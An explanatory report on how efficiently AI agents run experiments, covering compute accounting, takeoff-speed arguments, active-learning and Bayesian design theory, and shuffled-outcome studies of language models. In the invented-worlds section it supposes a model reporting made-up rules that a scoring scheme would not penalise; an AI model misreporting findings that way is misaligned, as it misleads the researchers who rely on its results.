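# How efficiently AI agents run experiments and what that means for takeoff speed

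## Experiments as an input to AI progress

Artificial intelligence (AI) research is largely experimental. Researchers can seldom tell from theory alone whether a new model design, data source or training method will help, so they train one model with the change and one without it, and compare the two. Each comparison takes computing power, or compute, on expensive chips. Experiment efficiency is the amount of research progress per unit of experimental resource, which is mostly compute in AI research but may be samples or laboratory time in other sciences.

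Experiment efficiency matters for forecasts because AI systems now do a growing share of AI research. If they learn more from each experiment than human researchers do, the research could speed up sharply without more chips. Otherwise, the supply of compute will limit how fast it goes, however many automated researchers a company runs.

### From an idea to a training run

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides AI research and development (R&D) into four activities: choosing ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results, which suggest new ideas. Most companies keep the details of this work private, but Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) gives an unusually full account of how the company built SmolLM3, a language model with 3 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

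The team began by training a small model, with 1 billion parameters, on 45 billion tokens, or word fragments. This took about a day and a half on eight of Nvidia's H100 chips, or roughly 290 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one AI chip running for one hour). The team then changed one thing, trained the model again and compared the results. Researchers call such a run an ablation. When a change helped, the team added it to the baseline and tested the next change against the new baseline. For larger tests, it trained the full 3-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens. The final run used 11 trillion tokens and 276,480 GPU-hours, nearly a thousand times as many GPU-hours as one small test.

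Researchers run the small tests because intuition is unreliable. For example, training on a large archive of scientific papers does not produce stronger models and can make small ones worse, even though one would expect the papers to be excellent training text. In Hugging Face's experience, researchers can safely drop a change that hurts a small model, but a change that helps one still needs a longer test on a model closer to the final size.

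Researchers usually look first at the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls it an excellent research tool, partly because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, the long first stage of training on raw text. But the loss can also mislead, since a model trained on Wikipedia reaches a lower loss than one trained on web pages only because Wikipedia is easier to predict. Hugging Face therefore also scored its test models on sets of questions.

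Larger developers also test on smaller models before a big training run, but at a larger scale. The Chinese company Moonshot ran some of the tests for Kimi K2, a model with a trillion parameters, on a model with 3 billion. At Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, Ted Moskovitz leads a team that studies how to turn compute into better models. In an interview with Air Street Press, *Turning compute into intelligence*, he describes passing useful results to the people who decide on the big training runs, to reduce their uncertainty before they commit the compute. Tests cannot remove all uncertainty, however. Hugging Face had to restart its final run after a trillion tokens because of a scaling problem that its tests had not caught.

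### What the experiments cost

Experiment compute is the computing power that a developer spends on testing ideas rather than on training the final model or serving users. For SmolLM3, ablations and debugging together took 161,280 GPU-hours, more than half as much as the final run. Ablations accounted for 115,200 of those hours. The team ran over a hundred of them, so each took at most about 48 GPU-days on average.

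At companies that compete on capability, research takes a much larger share of compute. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimated that final runs took 9.6% of R&D compute spending at OpenAI, 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. These shares are similar even though OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, while the two Chinese companies spent $141 million and $216 million over roughly comparable periods.

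Besides experiments, the remainder includes generating synthetic training data and training models that the companies never release. The experiments' share of actual computation is probably smaller than their share of spending, because chips sit idle more often during research, between runs or after a failed job. The OpenAI figure is also weaker because Epoch AI, the research group behind these estimates, built it from press reports of documents for investors, which included projections for the last quarter of the year.

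Spending has since grown quickly. Epoch AI put OpenAI's projected R&D compute spending for 2025 at about $9 billion. Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure of all kinds in the third quarter of 2026 alone. That figure does not show how much went to experiments. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) treat experimental compute, training compute and the compute that runs AI researchers as separate inputs, and ask AI companies to publish how they divide their spending. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers report three things, one of which is compute allocation.

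### An accounting identity

A simple identity connects these quantities:

*rate of progress = (compute per week ÷ compute per experiment) × average gain per experiment*

The part in brackets is the number of experiments a week. "Progress" can be any measure of improvement. One convenient measure is algorithmic efficiency, which Cunningham and colleagues define as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability.

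Suppose a laboratory has 10,000 GPU-days of experiment compute a week and each experiment takes 100 GPU-days, so it can run 100 experiments a week. If 1 in 20 succeeds and each success improves efficiency by 1%, the average gain per experiment is 0.05% and efficiency rises by about 5% a week (5.1% if the gains compound). These numbers are invented but not absurd. Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates that include a threefold gain a year for pretraining and a tenfold gain for the entire process of building a model, or about 2% and 4.5% a week.

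The laboratory can double its pace in several ways:

| Change | Experiments a week | Successes a week | Progress a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 5 | 5% |
| Compute doubles to 20,000 GPU-days | 200 | 10 | 10% |
| Cost per experiment halves to 50 GPU-days | 200 | 10 | 10% |
| Success rate doubles to 1 in 10 | 100 | 10 | 10% |
| Size of a success doubles to 2% | 100 | 5 | 10% |

Doubling a lab's compute and halving the compute each experiment uses both double the number of experiments it can run, but the two methods have very different limits. More compute requires money, chips and electricity. Smaller experiments become unreliable once the test model is too small to predict how the full-size one will behave. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) removed key innovations of 2012 to 2023 one by one from small training runs. They could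 account for less than a tenfold gain in efficiency at that scale, while an earlier estimate had put the total gain over those years at 22,000-fold. Part of the gap comes from scale-dependent innovations, whose benefit grows with training compute, so small tests understate them.

The success rate starts at 1 in 20 and cannot exceed 1 in 1, so choosing better ideas can speed up this laboratory at most twentyfold. (A researcher certain of success could skip the test, but that saving belongs under cost per experiment.) The size of a success has no such limit. A single discovery that doubled training efficiency would be worth about 70 compounding gains of 1%. The success rate on its own is therefore a poor measure of how well a laboratory experiments. If this laboratory switched to bolder ideas, of which only 1 in 100 worked but each success brought a 10% gain, it would fail more often but progress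 twice as fast.

The terms also depend on each other. If the laboratory halves the cost of its tests but misses half of the good ideas because the results are noisier, it gains nothing.

Experiment efficiency is the average gain per experiment divided by the compute per experiment. The example laboratory gets 1% of progress from every 2,000 GPU-days. Its efficiency rises if experiments use less compute, succeed more often or produce larger gains when they succeed, but it doesn't change if the laboratory only adds more compute.

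Experiment efficiency is a property of the research that produces a learning algorithm. It differs from the algorithm's sample efficiency, which is how little training data a model needs to reach a given level of performance. A team could find a very sample-efficient training method through years of wasteful trial and error. The two are related, though, because a model that learns from less data may also require fewer resources to test.

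AI agents that write code and launch runs around the clock can easily multiply the number of experiments, but on a fixed budget, more runs means smaller runs. If agents run twice as many experiments and each one yields half as much information, total progress is the same. Saponati observes in *what if we make research compute-bound?* that a research system can produce thousands of experiments and learn almost nothing, and that two systems can use the same amount of compute and gain completely different amounts of understanding.

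### Takeoff speed and the software intelligence explosion

Takeoff speed is how fast AI capabilities grow once AI systems do most AI research. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) calls the fast end an intelligence explosion, meaning an acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less. But Cunningham and colleagues reserve the phrase for the mathematical case in which capabilities reach infinity in finite time.

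A software intelligence explosion is a period in which AI progress accelerates because AI is improving algorithms and data, while the stock of chips stays fixed. The term comes from Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Software here means nearly everything except the hardware, including model designs, training methods, data, prompts and the programs that let a model use tools. Holding the stock of chips fixed is a simplification, since companies would keep buying them, but it isolates the fastest feedback loop. A company can put a better AI system to work on research almost at once, while new chips and data centres take years.

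In this loop, AI systems enlarge the research workforce, which then builds better AI systems. Chan, Winter and colleagues estimate that AI could supply the equivalent of 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, compared with the few thousand people the leading companies employ. They divide the roughly 10 trillion tokens OpenAI can generate each day by the roughly 500,000 a model produces on a task that would take a human a working day. The estimate assumes that expert-level AI systems will cost about as much to run as present ones.

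All those researchers would share the same chips, so fixed compute would limit how many experiments they could run in parallel. Forethought lists this limit as one of two major obstacles to a software intelligence explosion. The other is the months it takes to train each new generation of models.

A one-time gain in experiment efficiency makes progress faster but doesn't make it keep accelerating. If the example laboratory doubles its experiment efficiency once, its pace rises from 5% a week to 10% and stays there. For progress to accelerate on fixed compute, each generation of AI systems has to improve experiment efficiency enough to bring the next improvement sooner.

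### The claim and its premises

Some people expect experimental design, more than raw compute, to govern how fast AI-driven research accelerates. That claim needs four things to be true.

More efficient experiments speed up AI progress only if experiments are the bottleneck, rather than ideas or programming time. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, describes labour and compute as limiting each other, since people need chips to test their ideas and chips are useless without ideas to test. Even if experiments are the bottleneck, the ones that matter may be too large for clever design to shrink. In Whitfill and Wu's (2025) economic model from *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, whether research labour can substitute for compute depends on how much progress relies on experiments at the scale of the largest models.

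For AI agents to gain much by running experiments more efficiently, current experiments must also waste much of their compute. A run is wasted if it could not have changed any decision, if a bug spoiled it, or if a smaller run would have settled the question. A failed experiment that rules out a bad idea is not waste. Hugging Face warns that flawless tests of irrelevant choices waste as much compute as sloppy tests of important ones. If 19 failures in every 20 experiments are unavoidable when exploring new ideas, agents can save little compute.

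AI systems must get more progress from each GPU-day than the human researchers they assist or replace, not just do the same work faster. That requires them to remove wasted compute, which they might do through research taste (the skill of choosing experiments that turn out to be valuable) or by designing smaller tests and catching errors before a run starts.

Finally, the gain must more than offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Chan, Winter and colleagues note that in fields from agriculture to computer hardware, a steady rate of progress has required more and more research effort as the easy discoveries run out. The compute needed for each experiment can grow too. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogued 36 pretraining innovations and found that the compute needed to develop the resource-heavy ones doubled every year.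 Suppose the compute needed for every experiment in the example laboratory doubled over a year, while the success rate fell from 1 in 20 to 1 in 40. On the same chips, the laboratory would run 50 experiments a week, and its progress would drop from 5% to 1.25%. Better experimentation would have to raise progress fourfold to restore the old pace, and by more than that to accelerate it.

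## How much well-chosen experiments can save

For several idealised problems, statisticians and computer scientists have worked out how many experiments a researcher can save by choosing each one well. The saving varies enormously between problems. Comparing experiments requires a measure of how much a researcher can expect to learn from each.

### Expected information gain

Lindley (1956), in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, proposed such a measure for experiments whose purpose is to gain knowledge rather than to reach a decision. The researcher starts with a prior, p(θ), which assigns a probability to each possible answer θ. For each design ξ (what to vary and what to measure), the researcher also needs a model, p(y | θ, ξ), of how likely each result y would be if θ were true. Once the result is in, Bayes' rule turns the prior into a posterior, p(θ | y, ξ). Rainforth,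 Foster and colleagues (2023), in *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design*, write the expected information gain as

*EIG(ξ) = E[log p(θ | y, ξ) − log p(θ)]*

where E is the average over all possible answers and results, weighted by their probability. With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit, and one bit is enough to halve a set of equally likely answers.

Suppose a training run has begun to fail, and exactly one of eight recent code changes is to blame. Undoing one change and rerunning the training has a 1 in 8 chance of fixing the problem and yields 0.54 bits of information on average. Undoing four changes has an even chance of fixing it and yields one bit. An engineer who undoes half of the remaining candidates each time finds the faulty change in three runs, while testing them one at a time takes 4.4 runs on average and can take seven.

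The same quantity has a second form:

*EIG(ξ) = E[log p(y | θ, ξ) − log p(y | ξ)]*

In this form, an experiment scores well if the researcher cannot predict the result now but could if they knew θ. A run scores zero if everyone can already foresee its outcome, or if the outcome is pure chance, because knowing θ would not help predict it.

The formula ignores how much compute each experiment uses, so a laboratory short of compute should compare the expected gain per GPU-hour. The choice of θ also matters, because a researcher can learn a great deal about something unimportant. Rainforth and colleagues note that people who train a model usually care about its predictions, while the standard calculation measures information about its parameters.

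Researchers can design all their experiments in advance or design each one after seeing the previous result. The adaptive approach usually works better, according to Rainforth and colleagues, although the common practice of picking the best next experiment generally doesn't produce the best series overall.

*Model Discovery Agent* (Murphy, 2026) measured the benefit of choosing experiments well on simulated enzyme reactions. The program looks for a formula that predicts a reaction's speed from seven inputs, such as temperature and acidity. A language model proposes candidate formulas, and the program runs the experiment on which the most probable candidates disagree most, which approximates choosing the one with the highest information gain. After 15 measurements on each of 12 reactions, the squared prediction error was 31% or 13% of the error with random experiments, depending on the statistical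 method used to weigh the formulas. The uncertainty is large, with 95% intervals of 13% to 70% and 6% to 29%, respectively.

### Bayesian optimisation

Often a researcher only wants the best setting and has no need to understand the rest. Bayesian optimisation searches for it by fitting a probabilistic model to past trials and using the model to pick the next one. Suppose a team wants the learning rate (how far each training step moves a model's parameters) that gives the highest test score. It proceeds as follows:

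1. The team runs a few trials at widely spaced learning rates.
2. It fits a model to the results, typically a Gaussian process, which assumes that similar settings give similar scores. For every untried setting x, this model provides a predicted score μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x), which is larger the further x lies from past trials.
3. It picks the setting with the highest value of μ(x) + κσ(x), where κ is a weight on uncertainty.
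4. It runs that trial, adds the result to the data and returns to step 2 until the budget runs out.

The rule in step 3 is the upper confidence bound. *Parallelizing Exploration-Exploitation Tradeoffs with Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (2012) describes it as a trade-off between settings that already look good and settings about which little is known. For example, if κ is 2 and the model predicts 70 ± 1 for setting A, 68 ± 3 for B and 60 ± 4 for C, their upper confidence bounds are 72, 74 and 68. The team tries B, even though A has the best prediction, because B could turn out much better. If B scores only 68, the team turns to A. The saving comes from skipping trials like C, which the team may never run.

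The method can skip C only because results at some settings carry information about others. If researchers can assume nothing about how settings relate, they can't expect to do well when there are many to choose from. Each trial also requires a full training run, unless the team stops poor runs early.

### Finding a threshold

Active learning means using the results so far to choose which data points to label or measure next. In the standard example, each point on a line from 0 to 1 is labeled 0 below an unknown threshold and 1 above it, and the goal is to locate the threshold to within 0.001. The highest learning rate at which training stays stable is a threshold of this kind.

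When a learner picks points at random, a new label helps only if its point falls between the highest point known to be a 0 and the lowest known to be a 1. After 100 labels that gap is about 0.02 wide, so the next label has about a 98% chance of adding nothing. Narrowing the gap to 0.001 takes on the order of 1,000 labels. A learner who always tests the middle of the gap halves it each time and needs about 10 labels, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024.

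Dasgupta explains in *Coarse sample complexity bounds for active learning* that reaching an error of ε takes on the order of 1/ε labels with random choice and on the order of log(1/ε) with this binary search. The saving is exponential and grows with the precision required. An error of one in a million would take on the order of a million random labels but only about 20 chosen ones. No method can do much better than binary search, because a label with two possible values carries at most one bit, and picking out one of 1,000 segments takes about ten bits.

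### Problems where choosing saves little

Now suppose the label is 1 only inside an interval 0.001 wide, and 0 everywhere else. Nearly every test returns 0 and rules out just one of about 1,000 possible places for the interval. Dasgupta proves that any learner must test about half of these places to have an even chance of finding the right one. The same problem arises when a straight line divides points on a circle into two groups and cuts off only a thin slice.

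Wide intervals are much easier. If the interval covers a tenth of the line, about ten random tries will find a point inside it, and two binary searches will then locate its edges, using roughly 30 labels in total. The difficulty therefore depends on the true answer as well as the type of problem.

Dasgupta's splitting index, ρ, measures this difficulty using pairs of candidate answers that are too far apart for both to be acceptable. For any set of such pairs, some available test is guaranteed to eliminate at least one candidate from at least a share ρ of them, whatever the result. In the hard cases the learner needs at least about 1/ρ labels, and a number proportional to 1/ρ is enough, apart from logarithmic factors. The index is 1/2 for thresholds and about ε for very short intervals, where choosing the tests doesn't reduce the number of labels needed.

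Hanneke and Yang (2014), in *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning*, use a simpler count, the star number. It is the largest number of points that can be chosen so that, for each point, some candidate answer differs from a shared reference answer at that point and at none of the others. If labels contain no errors, a learner is guaranteed an exponential saving only when the star number is finite. It is 2 for thresholds and infinite for intervals that can be any width. Prior knowledge can make it finite. If the learner knows in advance that the interval is at least 0.1 wide, the star number falls to about 20.

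These results assume that the learner picks from an existing pool of points, but an experimenter can often construct a new test. Wang and Dughmi (2026) show in *On the Sample Complexity of Active Learning with Membership Queries* that constructing tests restores the exponential saving for straight lines in two dimensions, because the learner can test points away from the circle to locate the line. Constructing tests does not help with short intervals, because any test outside the interval still rules out very little.

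AI research has both kinds of problem. Tuning a setting with a smooth effect is like finding a threshold, while looking for one good idea among many unrelated ones is like finding a short interval. If exactly one of 20 ideas works, and the failures reveal nothing about the others, a laboratory needs about ten tests on average to find it. It could need fewer if it combined several ideas in one run, much as the engineer undid several code changes at once, but only if the bad ideas don't hide the good one's effect.

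### The limit set by noise

So far, repeating a test has always given the same result. Real training runs vary, and two runs with identical settings but different random seeds usually end with slightly different scores. To compare two versions of a model, researchers can train each version n times and compare the averages. If σ is the standard deviation from run to run, the difference between the averages has a standard error of σ√(2/n). To detect a true difference Δ reliably, researchers need it to equal z₁ + z₂ standard errors, where z₁ protects against false alarms and z₂ against missed effects. Solving for n gives the number of runs per arm, that is, for each version:

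*n = 2(z₁ + z₂)²σ²/Δ²*

At a two-sided 5% significance level, z₁ is 1.96. For 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting a real effect), z₂ is 0.84.

| Effect size (Δ/σ) | Runs per arm | Runs in total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 32 |
| 1/2 | 63 | 126 |
| 1/4 | 252 | 504 |
| 1/10 | 1,570 | 3,140 |

Each halving of the effect quadruples the number of runs needed to detect it. The example laboratory in the previous section could recognise a 1% improvement from a single experiment of 100 GPU-days. If its results varied by 2% from run to run, it would need 126 such runs. Researchers can reduce σ, for instance by training both versions on the same data in the same order, or they can test bolder changes with larger effects, but the number of runs will still depend on the square of σ divided by the effect.

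Choosing adaptively helps when there are many options and most are clearly bad. The number of trials needed to find the best option grows roughly as the sum of 1/gap², where the gap is how far each other option falls short of the best (Hillel, Koren and colleagues, 2013, *Distributed Exploration in Multi-Armed Bandits*). Suppose the best option has ten rivals, one of them 0.5σ behind and the other nine 2σ behind. The sum is 4 + 9 × 0.25, or 6.25. Testing all ten as thoroughly as the closest rival would bring it to 40, so dropping the clear losers early saves about 84% of the trials. If all ten rivals were 0.5σ behind, the sum would be 40 either way, and choosing adaptively would save no trials.

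Noise is a particular problem for binary search, because its tests cluster around the threshold, where results are often least clear. If at most a fraction β of labels are wrong at any point, Hanneke and Yang find that the number of labels needed rises by a factor of roughly 1/(1 − 2β)², which is 1.6 for 10% errors and 25 for 40%. The saving is still exponential, unless labels become close to coin flips near the threshold. The number of labels can then grow as a power of 1/ε, and choosing tests still requires fewer labels than random sampling, but the saving is much smaller.

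### The cost of a wrong model

*Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference* (2025) points out that researchers who design experiments this way use their model twice, once to choose the experiments and again to interpret the results. A mistaken model therefore also affects which data they collect. Rainforth and colleagues give the extreme case of a researcher who assumes that a relationship is a straight line. The most informative tests of a straight line are always at the two ends of the range, so the researcher never tests the middle. A team that made this assumption about learning rates would try only the lowest and the highest, and could miss every good value in between.

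Choosing experiments adaptively can even give worse results than choosing them at random. *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias* (2022) compared the two approaches in simulations. Adaptive choice reduced prediction error faster when the assumed curve was flexible enough to match the true one. When the model assumed a straight line but the true relationship was curved, adaptive choice led to worse predictions than random choice.

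One remedy is to check the model's predictions and add new hypotheses when the predictions are wrong. Murphy's program does this by asking the language model for more formulas. Murphy tested it on 57 reactions against a version restricted to nine built-in formulas. Most of the reactions followed none of the nine. After 15 measurements, the share of runs that met the accuracy standard was 33 percentage points higher for the full program than for the restricted version, and its error was about 6% as large. This improvement was larger than the one from well-chosen experiments in the 12-reaction test, which suggests that good hypotheses matter at least as much as good experimental designs.

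### Running experiments in parallel

An adaptive method needs each result before it can choose the next experiment, but a laboratory with many chips will want to run several at once. In the threshold example, a learner who runs m tests at the same time can space them evenly and divide the remaining range by m + 1. Each row of this table narrows the range to 1/1,024:

| Tests at once | Rounds | Total tests |
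|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 5 | 15 |
| 31 | 2 | 62 |
| 1,023 | 1 | 1,023 |

Small batches are a good tradeoff, since running three tests at a time halves the number of rounds and requires 50% more tests. But a learner who runs every test in one round loses the exponential saving.

Splitting the work among independent researchers similarly increases the total number of trials needed, even if each researcher adapts to their own results. Hillel and colleagues studied k players who search for the best of several noisy options and share their findings only once, at the end. They learn about √k times faster than one player, and in general no method does better under this restriction. A hundred players would finish about ten times faster than one player but use about ten times as many trials in total.

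Sharing results more often recovers much of the loss. *Collaborative Learning with Limited Interaction* (Tao, Zhang and Zhou, 2019) shows that K agents who share results over R rounds of work can achieve a speed-up of about K^((R−1)/R), ignoring logarithmic factors. For 100 agents, that is about 10 with two rounds, 22 with three and 40 with five. In Bayesian optimisation, a team can also choose a well-spread batch of trials before any results arrive, because a Gaussian process's uncertainty depends on where the trials are and not on their scores.

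AI agents can share results almost instantly, so communication need not slow them much, but the length of their experiments may. If an informative training run takes a week, a laboratory can adapt to its results only about 50 times a year, and extra chips can increase that number only by shortening the run.

### What this implies for AI research

Price and Zhou (2023) observe in *A Competitive Algorithm for Agnostic Active Learning* that, even if no candidate answer is assumed to be exactly right, active learning needs exponentially fewer labels than passive learning for some problems and offers little or no improvement for others. No general figure can therefore be given for how much compute better experiments could save. The saving depends on how much one result reveals about other possible experiments, and on whether the researcher knows enough to use that information.

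The savings also depend on the mix of problems. If half of a laboratory's experiment compute goes to questions where choosing experiments well saves no compute, then even a perfect experimenter who answered all the other questions using no compute could only double the laboratory's efficiency. If the share is 90%, better choices could raise efficiency by at most 11%.

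## Whether language models learn from the experiments they run

The savings from adaptive design depend on the experimenter using each result to choose the next test. When a language model chooses experiments, it can draw on prior knowledge from training and on the results so far, which the surrounding software adds to its prompt. The model's parameters stay fixed throughout, so the results can influence its choices only through the prompt.

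A good score does not show whether a model is learning from its experiments or relying on its training. Suppose a model has to find genes that affect the immune system, and it keeps finding more of them than random choice would. It may have picked up what the successful genes have in common, or it may be working through a list of well-known genes that it could have written before the first experiment. A model that only follows such a list gains nothing from the results and would have no advantage over random choice on a question that its training text did not cover.

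### The shuffled-outcome test

Gupta, Hartford and Liu (2025), in *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains*, tested whether models learn from experimental results by giving them false ones. After each round of experiments, they randomly reassigned the outcomes among the tested genes. The model was still told correctly which genes it had tested and how many had succeeded, but not which ones had succeeded. If it had been learning from the results, shuffling them should have reduced the number of successes it found.

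The test used BioDiscoveryAgent, an existing program that shows a language model all past results and asks for the next batch of genes. The experiments were simulated with five sets of laboratory data, each recording what happens in human cells when one of more than 18,000 genes is switched off. Between 654 and 943 genes in each set counted as hits, and the model had five rounds of 128 genes to find them. Averaged over the five data sets, the number of hits was:

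| Model | True outcomes | Shuffled outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 53.1 | 54.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.5 | 39.1 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 27.8 | 30.0 |

Random choice found 30.3 hits. Qwen did no better than that and Llama only slightly better, so false results could have lowered their scores only a little, and the two small models provide little evidence either way. Claude's result is more informative. It found 75% more hits than random choice, and no fewer when the outcomes were false, so its advantage must have come from prior knowledge. However, each figure averages only five runs per data set, and the test could have missed a small effect.

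Gupta and colleagues also compared the two small models with two classical methods, Gaussian-process optimisation and linear UCB, which applies the upper confidence bound rule to a linear model. Both methods used numerical descriptions of the genes taken from the language model, so they could outperform the agents only by making better use of the experimental results. The better of the two beat the Llama agent on four of the five data sets and the Qwen agent on all five. But the Gaussian process was erratic, finding 148 hits in one data set and doing worse than random choice in the other four. Linear UCB did much better with gene descriptions designed for biology, averaging 84 hits.

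Gupta and colleagues then built a hybrid, LLMNN. The language model names five promising genes, and a simple program fills the rest of the batch with their nearest untested neighbours. With Claude 4 Sonnet, the best version averaged about 91 hits. Replacing the model's five genes with random ones cut this to 48, so much of the hybrid's success came from the model's prior knowledge.

The hybrid did less well at finding molecules with extreme values of a property, such as solubility in water. Even with Claude 4 Sonnet, it did worse than linear UCB on two of three data sets. Gupta and colleagues expected prior knowledge to help less with molecules than with genes, because the human genome is finite and well studied, while there may be 10⁶⁰ small molecules. They ran the shuffling test only on genes.

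### Repeats with newer models

Models released after Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) do respond to results. Wainrib, Bodinier and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Scientist Agents Learn from Lab-in-the-Loop Feedback?*, repeated the shuffling test with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The task was to find genes that change a chosen feature of a cell's appearance when they are switched off. The model could test 1,000 of about 8,000 genes, in ten rounds of 100. It found an average of 29.3 such genes when shown the true outcomes, 20.4 when shown none and 18.4 when shown shuffled ones. Random choice found 11.0. The model did better with true outcomes than with shuffled ones on all ten features.

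The previous version, Sonnet 4.5, found 21.8 hits with true outcomes and 20.1 without them, a difference that was not significant. About 45% of the genes it proposed after seeing results were missing from the list of available genes, and the software filled much of each batch at random. Its apparent failure to learn may therefore be partly a failure to follow instructions. Wainrib and colleagues caution that the newer model also differs in other ways, such as its knowledge of biology.

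The setup made learning easier, because the outcomes contained no experimental noise and genes in the same family often had the same effect. The software also counted the most common name prefixes among the hits and put them in the prompt. Related genes often share a prefix, so part of the gain may come from this count rather than from the model.

Seeing results helped much less on a broader set of experiments. *Biology-in-the-loop* (Edwards, De Brouwer and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 20 gene screens of different kinds, again with ten rounds of 100 genes. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 4.71 times as many hits as expected from random choice when it saw the outcomes and 4.38 times as many when it didn't. For GLM-5.1, the figures were 4.00 and 3.65. Seeing the outcomes added about 8% and 10%, compared with 44% for Sonnet 4.6 in the cell-appearance task. One possible reason is that prior knowledge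 already helped so much in these screens. Without outcomes, Sonnet 4.6 found only 1.9 times as many hits as random choice in the cell-appearance task.

The finding that language models ignore experimental results is therefore out of date, at least for the strongest models. How much they gain from results depends heavily on the task.

### Searching where prior knowledge is thin

A model can respond to results and still search badly. Redko, Ivanova and colleagues (2026), in *Prior Knowledge or Search?*, asked three open-weight models, the largest of them DeepSeek-V4-Pro, to minimise unknown functions. The models saw only the allowed range of each setting and the results of their own trials. They had 50 trials per problem, as did CMA-ES, a classical method that samples settings from a bell-shaped cloud and shifts and reshapes the cloud towards the best results. The table gives the average number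 of problems on which each did better:

| Problems | Language model | CMA-ES |
|---|---|---|
| 100 made-up formulas, two settings | 82 | 18 |
| 100 physical systems, two settings | 40 | 60 |
| 48 standard tests, two settings | 26 | 22 |
| 48 standard tests, five settings | 13 | 35 |

The language models took the best point so far and tried something close to it. This works on the made-up formulas, which have many low points, so going downhill from almost anywhere leads to a decent one. The best settings of the physical systems are isolated, and finding them takes wider exploration. On those systems, the models probed about 22% of the range on average, against 71% for CMA-ES. In a separate check, Redko and colleagues gave the models ten random trials and asked for the next one. The models again proposed a point near the best of the ten, even when the prompt told them to act as Bayesian optimisers.

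These models would probably fail to find good settings if someone shuffled their results, so they would pass Gupta's test for learning. But they mainly use the best result and neglect what the others reveal about unexplored areas. Bayesian optimisation needs fewer experiments because it uses that information.

Redko and colleagues found a similar dependence on prior knowledge when models wrote fast low-level programs for AI chips, a task closer to AI research. After each round of feedback, more of the models' programs generally worked in CUDA, a common language for this purpose, but fewer worked in TVM's much rarer language. A classical search program also beat the models on roughly 70% of TVM programs for unusual input sizes.

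A stronger model does better, but partly because it recognises the problem. In *Frontier LLMs are effective batch optimizers* by Hu, Chennakesavalu and Graff (2026), Claude Opus 5 beat a Gaussian-process optimiser on most of ten test problems, with 120 trials each. The problems were five textbook functions, each in a plain version and a disguised version with its settings reordered, flipped and stretched and its output rescaled. On some plain functions, Opus 5 recognised the shape and went straight to the exact optimum. It did clearly worse on the disguised versions of the three functions with the most settings, while the Gaussian process did equally well on both versions.

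The same model was good at designing molecules, which it could write as text. After 210 evaluations per task, its ten best molecules averaged 0.596 across 23 tasks, about the same as GenMol, a specialist model trained on drug-like molecules. ExLLM, which adds much more purpose-built software to a language model, reached 0.738.

### Experiments in invented worlds

Researchers can make prior knowledge nearly useless by inventing a world with its own laws, so that any law a model finds there must come largely from its experiments. Rowstron and Chadha (2026), in *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?*, built five such worlds for the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, each with about five hidden rules. Their program, Albert, uses a language model in separate roles to propose hypotheses, choose the most useful one to test, and run the experiment with simulated instruments.

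GPT-5.5 found all five rules of the chemistry world, while Gemini 3.5 Flash found two. In the cause-and-effect world, Gemini found every rule and GPT-5.5 missed one. Neither model found more than three of the five rules in the ecology, physics or genetics world.

These results show that current models can discover unfamiliar rules by experiment, but overstate how reliably they do so. Each figure is the best of three attempts. A model that solves a world a third of the time would have about a 70% chance of getting full marks. The scoring also has no penalty for wrong rules, so a model that found three rules and made up two more would score the same as one that reported only the three. The score doesn't depend on how many experiments a model runs, so it doesn't measure experiment efficiency.

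Individual runs in other invented worlds show how models succeed or fail at learning from their results. *Learn2Play Bench* (2026) describes an agent based on Claude Opus 5 that plays a game about combining gems and rewrites its own instructions between rounds. After one combination failed, it wrote instructions that ruled out whole classes of untried combinations, and its score stalled at 83. In a game about choosing dishes for a banquet, an agent using GPT-5 Mini kept serving the first dish on the menu, although guests had both accepted and rejected dishes in that position. An agent using Kimi K3 instead compared the accepted dishes, worked out that sourness and temperature were irrelevant, and tested saltiness next. These single cases do not show how common each behaviour is.

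Models also struggle with misleading data. In *CausalGame* (2026), many models moved away from a starting design that was better than similar designs but not the best overall. They got stuck on it again when the data became more biased or the choices more complicated.

### Combining language models with statistical methods

If language models are strong at the start and weak at using later results, a natural remedy is to let them begin and have a statistical method take over. Edwards and colleagues tried this with AssayFormer, a small model trained on 1,349 past gene screens to choose the next batch from the results so far. Alone, AssayFormer found 4.83 times as many hits as random choice. It started slowly and kept improving, while Gemini 3.1 Pro started well and levelled off. When Gemini chose the first three batches and AssayFormer the other seven, they found 5.67 times as many hits as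 random choice, about 20% more than Gemini alone. This approach requires a large archive of similar experiments, and adding past screens was still improving AssayFormer when there were none left to add. In the same comparison, the hybrid by Gupta and colleagues found only 2.39 times as many hits as random choice.

The handover can also be gradual. *Bayesian Optimization with Rich Auxiliary Information via LLMs* (2026) describes LLINBO, which chooses at random between a language model's proposal and a Gaussian process's. The probability of choosing the Gaussian process's proposal rises over time.

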